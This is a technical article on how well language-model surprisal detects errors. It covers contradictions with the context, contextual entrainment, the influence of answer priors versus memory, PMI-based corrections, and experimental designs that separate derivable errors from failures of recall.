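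The items come from three sources. The researchers drew 1,000 test pairs, half of them contradictions, from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions. They used a task involving negation from bAbI, a set of artificial reasoning tasks, to build 120 pairs about where people are. They also made three sets of 100 pairs from the database Wikidata, one each about capitals, official languages and the companies behind software products.

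Averaging over words requires a probability for each word, and token probabilities don't supply it directly. The tokenizers of these models mark where a word begins but not where it ends. The token "John" can be a complete word or the beginning of "Johnson", so its probability is too high for "John" alone. Shi and colleagues build on a correction by Pimentel and Meister:

$$p(w \mid C) = p(\text{tokens of } w \mid C)\cdot\frac{P(\text{a new word begins} \mid C, w)}{P(\text{a new word begins} \mid C)}$$

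where $C$ is the context before the word $w$. If the token "John" has a probability of 0.3, a new word is certain to begin there, and the chance that another new word begins right after "John" is 0.8, the word has a probability of 0.24. Its surprisal rises from 1.74 to 2.06 bits.

The correction can change which of two words has the higher surprisal. If a tokenizer splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", the uncorrected surprisal of "mat" cannot exceed that of "matron", however odd "mat" would be in the sentence. In the paper's example, the corrected surprisals are 15.4 for "mat" and 13.8 for "matron".

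The researchers also tried a relative score, the difference between a word's surprisal and that of the most probable word in its place. Their algorithm finds the most probable word by building words token by token and keeping the ten best candidates at each step. With averaging, using the relative score changed the AUROC by at most about 0.03. The relative score is useless for greedy answers because it is always zero when the model has chosen the most probable word.

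The table lists AUROCs for plain surprisal in the "Since, therefore" frame, either averaged over the content words or taken from the last content word only. Sentence length alone gave AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

| Model | SNLI, mean | SNLI, last word | bAbI, mean | bAbI, last word | Wikidata, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
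| Gemma 3 4B | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98–1.00 |

The Wikidata scores are nearly perfect, but the design of the pairs could explain them even if the model isn't detecting contradictions. The appendix lists an example of each type. One contradictory pair consists of "The capital of Malta is Valletta" and "The capital of Malta is Brasília". The matching non-contradictory pair repeats the first sentence word for word. The languages and software pairs have the same form. A model that only tends to repeat its input would give "Valletta" a low surprisal and "Brasília" a high one, and would reach an AUROC of 1 without relating the two statements.

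Memory could produce the same result. In the paper's opening example, a model given only the hypothesis assigns "Brasília" a surprisal of 18.1 and "Valletta" 0.16. Across the capitals, the hypothesis alone also gave high accuracy at a suitable threshold. Shi and colleagues also tested the pairs with the two sentences swapped, so that memory favours the contradictory answer, but the non-contradictory pairs in that test are still repetitions. A better control would use premises that entail the answer without containing it, as the museum notice does.

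SNLI avoids exact repetition and gives a more conservative estimate, but some of its labels are looser than strict logic. It labels "An old woman sits on a rock" as contradicting "A child climbing a rock", which holds only if both captions describe the same picture. Surprisal also rises with oddness of any kind. "A bike is racing a cheetah" is neutral with respect to "A motorcycle races", but few models would assign it low surprisal. And since a caption can conflict with the premise at any word, the surprisal of the last word detects contradictions less well here than the average over the caption.

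On bAbI, the surprisal of the last word distinguishes contradictions much better than the average surprisal of the sentence, probably because of the names. In one type of non-contradictory pair, the premise is "Daniel is in the garden" and the hypothesis is "Mary is in the garden". "Mary" is new to the context, so it raises the average even though the sentence contradicts nothing. Contradictory pairs such as "Daniel is in the bathroom" and "Daniel is in the bedroom" keep the same name. The last word gives the person's location, so measuring only that word removes the noise from the names. But in the "Mary" example, the last word, "garden", also appears in the premise, so copying may account for part of the improvement.

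To turn the average into a detector, Shi and colleagues tuned thresholds on separate SNLI pairs (5.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for the other models) and used them on every dataset. Accuracy was 62% to 64% on SNLI and 54% to 73% on bAbI, where guessing gives 50%. When they drew SNLI pairs at their natural frequencies, about 31% were contradictions. Qwen reached about 71% accuracy on this sample with a newly tuned threshold, but a detector that never reports a contradiction would be right about 69% of the time. The AUROC was about 0.72, so the average carries some signal, but too little to support individual decisions.

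The researchers also supplied every hypothesis, so even these figures may flatter surprisal as a check on a model's own answers.

### Words that are already in the context

In one of the mistakes on bAbI, the context was "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", and "kitchen" had the third-lowest surprisal in the Llama model. When asked whether the two sentences contradict each other, the same model correctly answered that they do. "Kitchen" is a common word that often appears near "bedroom", and this association seems to outweigh the contradiction. The example may be part of the problem, since in a story the second sentence could mean that John has left the bedroom.

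That explanation doesn't work for negation. After the premise "John is not in the kitchen", "kitchen" again had the third-lowest surprisal in the hypothesis "John is in the kitchen". This was true even in the "Since, therefore" frame, which rules out John having moved between the two statements. Here the contradictory word also appears in the premise.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that merely mentioning a word makes it more probable in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. They placed a short distracting text before a factual question, either a related fact ("Japan is in Asia", before a question about which continent Greece is on), an unrelated fact or a single random word. In every setting, the distracting word became more probable as an answer, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Such words typically start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001.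 The distracting text can multiply that probability by 10 to 100, which lowers the word's surprisal by 3.3 to 6.6 bits.

A false statement in the context makes a model more likely to repeat its words than a true one does. When the context says that bananas are green inside, "green" becomes more probable as the inner colour of mangoes than "white" does when the context says that bananas are white inside. Distracting text can also improve the answer. If a sentence about Russian in Russia comes before the question of which language people speak in Argentina, Llama 3.1 8B becomes less likely to answer "love" or "football" and more likely to answer "Spanish".

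Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in logits in *Better and Worse with Scale*. In the 13-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT, putting one random word before the question raised that word's logit by 1.97, making it about seven times as likely relative to a word whose logit did not change. The rise was more than twice as large as in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model.

Entrainment lowers the surprisal of a wrong answer that appears anywhere in the context, even in a sentence about something else or one that denies it, but does not help a right answer that the context entails without mentioning. In the museum example, the notice contains "ten" but not "six", so entrainment favours a wrong answer. The same effect may explain why models confused similar figures with high confidence when Pawar and colleagues tested them on fictional companies. Both figures were in the prompt, so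 appearing there did not distinguish the right one from the wrong one.

### How much a misleading mention can hide

*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that allow a comparison between the effect of mentioning a word earlier and the effect of coherence. The researchers used 36 short Dutch stories on various topics, taken from studies of human reading, with four versions of each. In one example, someone eats one kind of fruit but not another, and the next morning "again" eats an apple. "Again" makes sense only if the person has eaten an apple before, and the versions differ in which fruits the earlier sentence mentions. The researchers tested six models trained mainly for Dutch and four multilingual ones.

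The table lists the average surprisal, in bits, of the phrase that corresponds to "an apple" in the last sentence. The models are GEITje, a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters, and a Dutch version of GPT-Neo with 125 million.

| Earlier in the story | Coherent? | GEITje 7B | GPT-Neo 125M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate a yellow apple, not a green apple | yes | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Ate a yellow apple, not a green pear | yes | 4.7 | 7.1 |
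| Ate a yellow pear, not a green apple | no | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Ate a yellow pear, not a green pear | no | 17.4 | 13.3 |

Both incoherent versions have higher surprisal than both coherent ones. But in GEITje, saying that Megan did not eat a green apple lowers the surprisal of the incoherent "apple" from 17.4 to 8.5 bits, making the word several hundred times more probable. The two middle rows each mention one apple, so the gap between them is a fairer measure of sensitivity to what happened in the story. That gap is 3.9 bits in GEITje and 0.9 bits in the small GPT-Neo. In both models, mentioning an apple affects surprisal more than the story's coherence does.

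Surprisal followed the same order across the four versions in all ten models. The researchers call the drop in the third row a coherence illusion because human readers make a similar error. People also read the incoherent word faster when a matching word came earlier, and surprisal from the two models in the table predicted how long readers looked at it.

In another set of stories, someone does eat an apple, but not the character who later eats one "again". A manager eats a pear, an assistant eats an apple, and later the manager "again" eats an apple. GEITje's surprisal at the phrase was 8.5 bits, compared with 4.9 when the manager had eaten the apple and the assistant a pear. GPT-Neo's surprisal was 9.5 bits in the first case and 9.4 in the second, so it hardly depended on who had eaten what.

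The wrong answers in these stories fit the context badly but don't strictly contradict it, because Megan could have eaten an apple on some earlier day. Still, they include attributing a fact about one person to another, an error that matters in practice. A summary that swaps two people's actions uses only words from the source, so surprisal will often understate the problem.

It may be hard to remove the attraction without also damaging useful behaviour. Niu and colleagues found that much of it comes from 3% to 10% of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Setting these heads' outputs to zero largely suppressed the effect of the distracting text. In a Dutch GPT-2, Takmaz and colleagues switched off the 25 heads whose attention differed most between the two incoherent versions. Surprisal changed in all three versions that had mentioned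 the apple earlier, coherent or not, but stayed the same in the fourth, which hadn't mentioned it, so the same heads seem to help with both real and illusory matches.

### Contradictions that take several steps

Shi et al., Niu et al. and Takmaz et al. all studied conflicts that a reader can spot in a single step. Errors in calculation and longer reasoning can also be identified from the context, but the evidence on them is less direct. Minut et al. planted errors in sums but tested spilled energy rather than surprisal. Villani et al. found that perplexity detected models' own errors in arithmetic word problems only moderately well.

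Surprisal should become a weaker signal of contradiction as the derivation gets longer, because a model computes each next-token distribution in one pass through a fixed number of layers. For example, if one pass isn't enough to work out a middle digit in the product of two ten-digit numbers, the model may give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 0.1. The right digit and a wrong one then both have a surprisal of about 3.3 bits. This correctly reflects the model's uncertainty, but it can't be used to separate right products from wrong ones, even though the question determines every digit.

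When a model writes out its steps, each step requires only a short derivation. In "50 + 8 = 59", the two numbers come right before the wrong sum, so a single forward pass is probably enough to give "59" a high surprisal. If the model then writes "so the answer is 59", the second "59" will have low surprisal because it follows from the line before. The error is therefore visible at only one token in the working, if anywhere. Scoring only the final answer helps when the rest of the text is padding, but here it would miss the error. Averaging over a long derivation would dilute the signal.

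For surprisal, a contradiction is derivable only if the model can derive it from the text already in the context, during the pass that produces the wrong token. This is a stricter condition than whether a careful reader could derive it, and meeting it may still not be enough to raise surprisal. When Shi and colleagues asked Llama directly about the bedroom and the kitchen, the prompt allowed only "True" or "False" as an answer. The model found the contradiction without any written reasoning, yet "kitchen" still had low surprisal as a continuation. Llama could detect the conflict, but apparently didn't use that ability enough when predicting the next word.

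On the capitals, Qwen's surprisal detected contradictions over a wider range of thresholds in the "Since, therefore" frame than when the two sentences simply followed each other. This may be because predicting a continuation is a different task from checking a claim, and a text can continue in many ways that would be poor answers to a question. A developer who wants to use surprisal to find contradictions should have the model score the answer as a conclusion from the text, although the negation example shows that this can fail even on a six-word premise.

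## What does surprisal measure when the answer has to be recalled?

When the context neither states nor entails the answer, a model can compute the answer's probability only from the question and its own parameters. Suppose someone asks where an obscure Brazilian footballer was born, and the training text contained almost nothing about him. From text about other people, the model can still learn that the answer is a place, that Brazilian footballers are usually born in Brazil, and that many of them are born in São Paulo. So it might give "São Paulo" a probability of 0.35 and the true answer, the much smaller city of Londrina, only 0.005. (These numbers are invented.) The false answer then has a surprisal of 1.5 bits and the true one 7.6 bits, so judging by surprisal, the false answer seems much less likely to be a hallucination.

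Both numbers reflect the answer prior, which is how typical each city is as the birthplace of a Brazilian footballer. They contain no information about this player.

If the context now includes a club's press release saying that the player was born in Londrina, the probability of "Londrina" might rise to 0.97 (0.04 bits of surprisal), and that of "São Paulo" might fall to 0.002 (9.0 bits). The ranking of the two answers has flipped, though the model and the question are the same.

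### Two parts of an answer's surprisal

For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, the log-probability splits into two terms:

$$\log p(a \mid q) = \log p(a) + \log \frac{p(a \mid q)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the answer prior, the probability of the answer before the question names a particular case. One could estimate it from a prompt such as "A Brazilian footballer was born in". The other term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between question and answer, which is positive if naming the player makes the answer more probable and negative if it makes it less probable.

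An answer's surprisal in bits is its prior surprisal minus the PMI. With the press release in the context, "Londrina" has a PMI of 7.60 bits, which cancels nearly all of its prior surprisal of 7.64. "São Paulo" has a PMI of −7.45 bits, which raises its surprisal from 1.51 to 8.97. Without the press release, and with no memory of the player, the PMI is zero for both cities, so each city's surprisal equals its prior surprisal.

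The identity holds for any probabilities, so it can't show that real models fall back on a prior. The split also depends on how much of the question one removes to estimate $p(a)$. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) gives the example of asking which Dutch city has the headquarters of the Dutch government, to which the answer is The Hague. If the reduced question still mentions the Netherlands but not the government, the most likely guess is Amsterdam. If it asks only which city has the headquarters of some organization, London or New York is more likely.

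### A simple mixture

The following formula is an illustration of how memory and prior could combine, not a description of how a model works inside:

$$p(a \mid q) = k\cdot\text{recall}(a) + (1-k)\cdot\text{prior}(a)$$

The number $k$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of memory for the case, and $\text{recall}(a)$ is the probability that memory alone would give answer $a$. When $k$ is zero, only the prior is left. Suppose any memory the model has of the footballer supports only the answer Londrina.

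| Strength of memory $k$ | São Paulo | Londrina | PMI of Londrina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 (1.5 bits) | 0.005 (7.6 bits) | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.315 (1.7 bits) | 0.105 (3.3 bits) | 4.4 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.245 (2.0 bits) | 0.304 (1.7 bits) | 5.9 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.035 (4.8 bits) | 0.901 (0.2 bits) | 7.5 bits |

"Londrina" becomes more probable than "São Paulo" only when $k$ exceeds about 0.26. At $k = 0.1$, memory raises the probability of "Londrina" to 21 times its prior, but the model still writes "São Paulo" under greedy decoding.

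At $k = 0$ the model answers "São Paulo" for every obscure player, with a surprisal of 1.5 bits. The answer is right for some players and wrong for others, but the surprisal is the same, so the AUROC is 0.5. Surprisal does vary across different kinds of question, because some answers are easier to guess. If the prior probability that a Brazilian player's first language is Portuguese is 0.98, that answer has a surprisal of 0.03 bits. A guess at his year of birth, with probability spread evenly over 30 years, has a surprisal of 4.9 bits. If the model is well calibrated, the guessed years will be wrong more often than the guessed languages, so surprisal still helps predict the risk of error. But it cannot identify which Brazilian player grew up speaking another language.

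### Signs of the prior in real models

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3 favours common words. On LAMA, a collection of facts written as unfinished sentences such as "Obama was born in", the model often answered "America" when the right answer was a rare name. It showed the same bias when sorting texts into 14 equally large classes, choosing "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across all the classes, the frequency of the class name correlated at 0.67 with how often the model chose it. But word frequency only roughly approximates the answer prior, which depends on the kind of question.

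In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) looked for the prior distribution inside the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. They used three tasks in which the right answer is sometimes an unusual string: counting repeated letters, forming an acronym from a list of words, and decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by one place. In one cipher question, the model decoded all seven letters of "infidel" correctly, one per line, and then answered "infield". In the counting task, it did well on multiples of ten and got most other numbers wrong every time.

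To measure the prior, the researchers told the model to guess the answer before it had seen the coded text, and recorded the logits of possible first tokens. They then gave it the real question and applied the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's internal state into logits as if it came from the last layer. This gives a rough picture of which answers are most likely at that layer. In some layers these logits correlated with the prior on nearly every question, and in others on almost none. However, the measure counts statistically significant correlations, and even a weak correlation can be significant when many tokens are ranked. It therefore shows where the prior is detectable, but not how strongly each layer affects the answer.

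The researchers also tried to reduce the influence of the prior by adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt or by training a single layer on a few thousand examples. None of the test answers appeared in those examples. The table gives the accuracy.

| Task | Original | With the added instruction | With one layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
| Shift cipher | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
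| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

The instruction doesn't explain how to count or form acronyms, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the questions it got wrong. The training results are harder to interpret because the examples could also have taught the model to do the tasks better. Training helped less on multiplication and on writing out a given number of letters, where every right answer is so rare that the model has no strong prior about it. This fits the idea that training mainly removed the prior's influence.

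None of these tasks tests factual recall. The letters are in the prompt, so the errors are contradictions derivable from the context, and the study shows that a prior can override even evidence in the context. The prior probably matters at least as much when the context has no such evidence, but the remedy may not carry over, because an instruction to ignore the prior can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a birthplace.

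### Popular and obscure subjects

Under the mixture, answers should depend on the prior mostly for subjects that the training text rarely covers. Researchers can't observe $k$, but they can test whether accuracy falls for such subjects. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The broadest topics have millions of published works and the narrowest have fewer than 50. An automated system compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with online databases and combined the results into a quality score between 0 and 1.

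For 16 models of known size, the researchers fitted the average quality with

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation between combinations of model and topic. In a simpler linear fit, each tenfold increase in the number of works raised quality by 0.08. At the low end, models wrote what the paper calls template fabrications, which follow the form of a reference without matching a real one. That is what one would expect if the answer prior supplied the title and authors.

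Smith and colleagues explain the formula by interference. A network stores more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the facts overlap, and the model can retrieve one only if its signal is stronger than the interference from the others. Facts mentioned more often have stronger signals. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit this account but don't rule out others.

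The number of times a subject and its answer appear together may matter more than the subject's fame, since a player can be famous even if few texts mention his birthplace. *LMEnt* (2025) grouped questions from the dataset PopQA by this count. On questions with high counts, small models trained only on Wikipedia performed about as well as Pythia and OLMo-1B, two open models trained with roughly a hundred times as much computing power.

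The effect of an entity's popularity also varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided entities into three groups by the number of statements about them in Wikidata and measured precision (the share of a model's claims that are correct) and recall (the share of the known facts it produces). From the least to the most popular group, DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 0.37 to 0.48 and its recall from 0.35 to 0.47. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Llama 4 Scout hardly changed on either measure. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's claims are more reliable when the subject is well known.

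A model can fail to recall a fact that its parameters encode. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the article's text up to that point, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but when questioned without the article and without written reasoning, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them. In the leading models, the share encoded differed by only a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, while the share recalled often differed by more than 25 points.

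The criterion for recall was stricter than the one for encoding, which explains part of the gap between them. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but it counted as recalled only if the model answered four different questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. Still, the results suggest that $k$ depends on both the fact and its wording. Although the article's text doesn't contain the answer, it can make the right answer far more probable than a bare question does. So even if surprisal follows the prior with one wording, it may reflect memory with another.

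### Well-learned facts

When a model has a strong memory of a fact, surprisal separates true from false answers without help from the context. This was the case for the capital of Malta in the test by Shi and colleagues, and models recall many other facts just as reliably. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that three models were more than 97% accurate in recalling the gender and age of public figures they recognized. Even the third of these people with the fewest page views were highly recognizable to the models.

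Surprisal may reflect some memory even when a model fails to produce the answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) ran 2,146 factual prompts with no supporting text. Some small models almost never named the right author of a book or founder of a company. The paper also compared the log-probability of the right answer with that of a random wrong one, and reports that the right answer scored higher in at least 50% of cases for every model and category. A minimum of 50% is weak evidence, because guessing between two options also gives 50%. The right answer also outscores a random wrong answer more easily than it outscores the most typical one. In the footballer example, "Londrina" might be more probable than a random village but less probable than "São Paulo".

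Surprisal therefore follows the prior only when memory is weak, and a dataset that mixes strong and weak memory can hide its failure to detect errors in the weak cases. Suppose a test covers the birthplaces of 60 famous players with $k = 0.9$ and 40 obscure ones with $k = 0$. The model gets all 60 famous players right, with surprisals of about 0.15 bits or less. For the other 40 it writes "São Paulo" every time, at 1.5 bits, and is right about 14 of them. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 67/74, or 0.91, for all 100 players, but 0.5 for the obscure players alone. A developer could use surprisal to tell which players the model remembers, but not which of the 40 guesses are wrong.

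The same effect could explain some of surprisal's success on factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA. Unless we know how well the model recalls each fact, we can't tell how much of that success comes from distinguishing familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

### Dividing out the prior

If the prior makes false answers look safe, one correction is to remove it and rank answers by PMI alone. In the mixture, this works whenever there is any memory ($k > 0$), because the ratio $p(a \mid q)/p(a)$ is $1-k$ for an answer that memory doesn't support and higher for the remembered answer. At $k = 0.1$, the ratio is 0.9 for "São Paulo" and 21 for "Londrina".

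*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) applied this correction when GPT-2 and GPT-3 chose between given answers, mainly because a model's probability is split among different wordings. In one question, someone wants to submerge himself in water, and the right choice is the rare phrase "whirlpool bath", but the model may assign more probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. Dividing the phrase's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt ("? the answer is:") makes up for its rarity.

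Compared with choosing the most probable answer, the ratio raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33% to 58% on the science questions of OpenBookQA and from 61% to 67% on CommonsenseQA. On ARC, another set of school science questions, it raised accuracy from 40% to 46% on the Challenge part but lowered it from 74% to 63% on the Easy part. This is partly because the Challenge part consists of questions that simple retrieval and word-association methods got wrong, so a typical-sounding answer there is often wrong. Many right answers in the Easy part are stock phrases, which the ratio penalizes for being common.

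Zhao and colleagues estimated the prior by replacing the subject of the question with a placeholder. For birthplaces, the prompt was "N/A was born in". Correcting for this prior raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on LAMA from 23.5% to 30.1% when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lowered it slightly with four examples (62.0% to 61.8%) and with eight (63.8% to 63.6%). The examples had probably already shown the model what kind of answer to give, so there was less to correct.

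Later tests found problems with the "N/A" placeholder. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that GPT-J performed better overall when a single random English word replaced "N/A". A longer string of "N/A" made the bias worse, so the placeholder isn't neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model may treat them as a match, and the estimated prior then reflects that match.

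*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) tested the ratio on six models and three multiple-choice datasets. The ratio always helped when the prompt did not list the choices. But the strongest models, text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5, did best when the prompt listed them, and in that setting the ratio generally lowered their accuracy. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, still prescribes the ratio for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA but not for ARC-Easy, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses it for the same three datasets.

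### A test on popular misconceptions

Goel applied the ratio to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common false beliefs. One question asks which fruit Adam and Eve ate according to the Bible. The Bible does not name the fruit, but "an apple" is the popular answer. Goel uses an answer's probability after a lone question mark as the prior, and calls the answer "surprisingly likely" if the actual question raises its probability more than that of the other answers. The idea comes from methods for paying survey participants. These methods reward answers that are more common than expected, because rewarding the most common answer would encourage people to give the answer they expect from others.

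The table gives the share of questions for which each rule selected a correct answer from the benchmark's list. All models are base models, and the largest ran as a compressed 4-bit version.

| Model | Lowest total surprisal | Lowest mean surprisal | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

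The ratio performs best in every row, but for the LLaMA models, averaging surprisal over tokens achieves most of the same gain over total surprisal. The ratio's advantage over this mean is only 4 to 7 percentage points for those models, but 16 points for GPT-2 XL. True answers in such a benchmark may often be longer because they correct a false assumption, and each extra token adds to their total surprisal. The ratio largely removes this length penalty because a long answer also has a low prior.

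The benchmark also favours any rule that avoids typical answers, because its creators, like those of ARC-Challenge, chose questions on which typical answers are likely to be false. In another of Goel's tests, the program took the answers with the highest probability given the question and chose the one with the lowest prior. Choosing from more than the top two seemed to work even better, although the rule uses the question less as more answers are included. Because of this bias, Goel also tested the ratio on two sets of questions without it, COPA (about causes) and StoryCloze (about story endings). The ratio mostly gave small gains, which suggests that it doesn't work only by reversing the usual choice.

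### When the ratio rewards odd answers

The ratio fails on some TruthfulQA categories. With LLaMA-2 7B, it raised accuracy from 0.33 to 0.73 on misconceptions but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.29 on logical falsehoods, a category that includes questions such as "Are all real numbers real numbers?", to which the ordinary answer is right. It also lowered accuracy from 0.75 to 0.08 on misinformation. Goel notes that in many of the categories where the ratio does worse, the benchmark's right answer is "I have no comment". That sentence suits almost any question, so no particular question makes it much more probable.

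Wiegreffe and colleagues give a general reason for such failures. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(a \mid q)}{p(a)} = \frac{p(q \mid a)}{p(q)}$$

and $p(q)$ is the same for every answer. The ratio therefore ranks answers by how strongly each one predicts the question. An answer that fits many questions predicts each of them only weakly, so the ratio penalizes it for being popular.

If the model's probabilities match how often answers are right, dividing out the prior makes its choices worse. At $k = 0.1$ in the footballer example, "São Paulo" has three times the probability of "Londrina" and would be the better choice, even though the ratio is higher for "Londrina". The correction can help when the prior is misleading, for example because the right answer has a rare wording, popular writing repeats a mistake, or someone has selected the questions to exclude typical answers.

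Very rare answers cause a different problem. Suppose a village has a prior of 0.00001, and a chance association between its name and the player's raises this to 0.0003, a ratio of 30. That is higher than the 21 for "Londrina", although the model still gives the village almost no probability. Subtracting the prior avoids this, because the village then scores only 0.00029 and "Londrina" 0.0995. Zhao and colleagues found that subtraction gave higher accuracy than division when the model could answer with any token. But Goel found that subtraction was only about as good as plain probability at choosing among the full-sentence answers in TruthfulQA. A whole sentence is so improbable without the question that there is usually almost nothing to subtract.

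Goel suggests using the ratio only for answers that have some minimum probability given the question. That would rule out the village, but the minimum needs tuning on other questions.

All of these experiments compare supplied answers to the same question, which is easier than judging whether a single answer that the model wrote is wrong. PMI is limited for judging single answers because no probability can exceed 1, so an answer's PMI can't exceed its surprisal under the prior. Even if a model assigns probability 1 to São Paulo as a player's birthplace, the PMI is at most 1.5 bits, and a detector that flags everything below 2 bits would flag the correct answer for every player born there.

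## How can one test whether an error was derivable or a failure of recall?

Checking the answer against the prompt shows whether an error was derivable, but not why the model made it. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but failed to use it. To separate these causes, researchers keep the question and the candidate answers fixed and change only the evidence.

### The basic experiment

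Suppose a museum closes at six and a model has answered "five". An experimenter supplies both answers to the model and records their surprisal in three versions of the prompt. One version contains no notice. In another, a notice says that the museum opens at ten in the morning and closes eight hours later. The last has a false notice, which gives the opening time as nine and therefore entails "five". For each version, the experimenter computes the margin

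$$m = s(\text{five}) - s(\text{six})$$

which is positive when the model favours the true answer. With probabilities of 0.7 for "five" and 0.2 for "six", the margin is −1.8 bits. The table gives invented margins for four kinds of model.

| Memory of this museum | Use of the notice | No notice | True notice | False notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | yes | −1.8 | +5.0 | −5.0 |
| weak | no | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
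| strong | yes | +4.2 | +6.6 | −2.4 |
| strong | no | +4.2 | +4.2 | +4.2 |

If a model with the margins in the top row writes "five" without a notice, it has made a recall error that the true notice would have corrected. If a model with the margins in the second row writes "five" with the true notice in its context, a reader can derive from the notice that "five" is wrong, but the model did not.

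The false notice is needed to show which of the two models with strong memory uses the notice, because both favour "six" when the notice is true. When the notice is false, "six" contradicts the context, so a score that detects derivable inconsistencies should flag it even though it is the true answer.

### Keeping everything else equal

Adding a notice also lengthens the prompt and introduces new words, and either change can shift the margin. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of added text on 6,557 questions from TriviaQA. They gave each model the correct evidence document, a version in which another model had replaced the right answer with a false one, or a document for a different question. For four of the six models, the table shows the share of questions each answered correctly.

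| Model | No document | Correct | False | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

For the smallest Qwen model, an irrelevant document lowered accuracy as much as a false one. The correct document raised accuracy by 38 percentage points over no document, but by 52 points over an irrelevant one. The second comparison is a better measure of the effect of the evidence itself, because both prompts contain a document.

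The museum notices show what a well-controlled set could look like. The true and false notices differ in one word, and neither contains "five" or "six", so the model can't succeed by copying. An irrelevant notice could say that the museum has ten rooms downstairs and eight more upstairs. It would have the same numbers and about the same length, but no information about closing time.

The wrong answer should also be of the same type as the right one and about as probable beforehand. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) applies this control in a related test of memory. It gives the model only the first token of the right answer and checks whether the model can complete it. A cue such as "Can" might lead to "Canberra" merely because few capitals begin that way, so the paper also cues the model with the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type and prior probability.

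Liu and colleagues summarize the effect of a context $C$ as the drop in the right answer's surprisal:

$$\text{gain} = s(\text{right} \mid q) - s(\text{right} \mid q, C)$$

The true notice lowers the surprisal of "six" from 2.32 to 0.07 bits, a gain of 2.25 bits. But a list of several museums' opening hours might make both "five" and "six" more probable. The change in the margin equals the right answer's gain minus the wrong answer's gain, so it shows whether the context makes the right answer more probable relative to the wrong one.

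### False statements against memory

The swapped test by Shi and colleagues is close to the false-evidence version. In their example, "Valletta" has a surprisal of 0.16 when "The capital of Malta is Valletta" stands alone. Its surprisal rises to 2.5 after the false premise "The capital of Malta is Brasília" and to 12.8 in the frame "Since the capital of Malta is Brasília, therefore". The false claim and the model's memory are the same in the last two cases, so the difference between them comes from how strongly the wording prompts the model to reason from the premise.

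Shi and colleagues ran the swapped test across the capitals only on Qwen3 4B. They had first checked that the model could name 90% of the capitals, so ignorance explains few of the failures. The model detected contradictions less accurately in the swapped test than with the original pairs, and the drop was smallest in the "Since, therefore" frame. They conclude that stored knowledge interferes with a false premise and that the frame reduces this interference.

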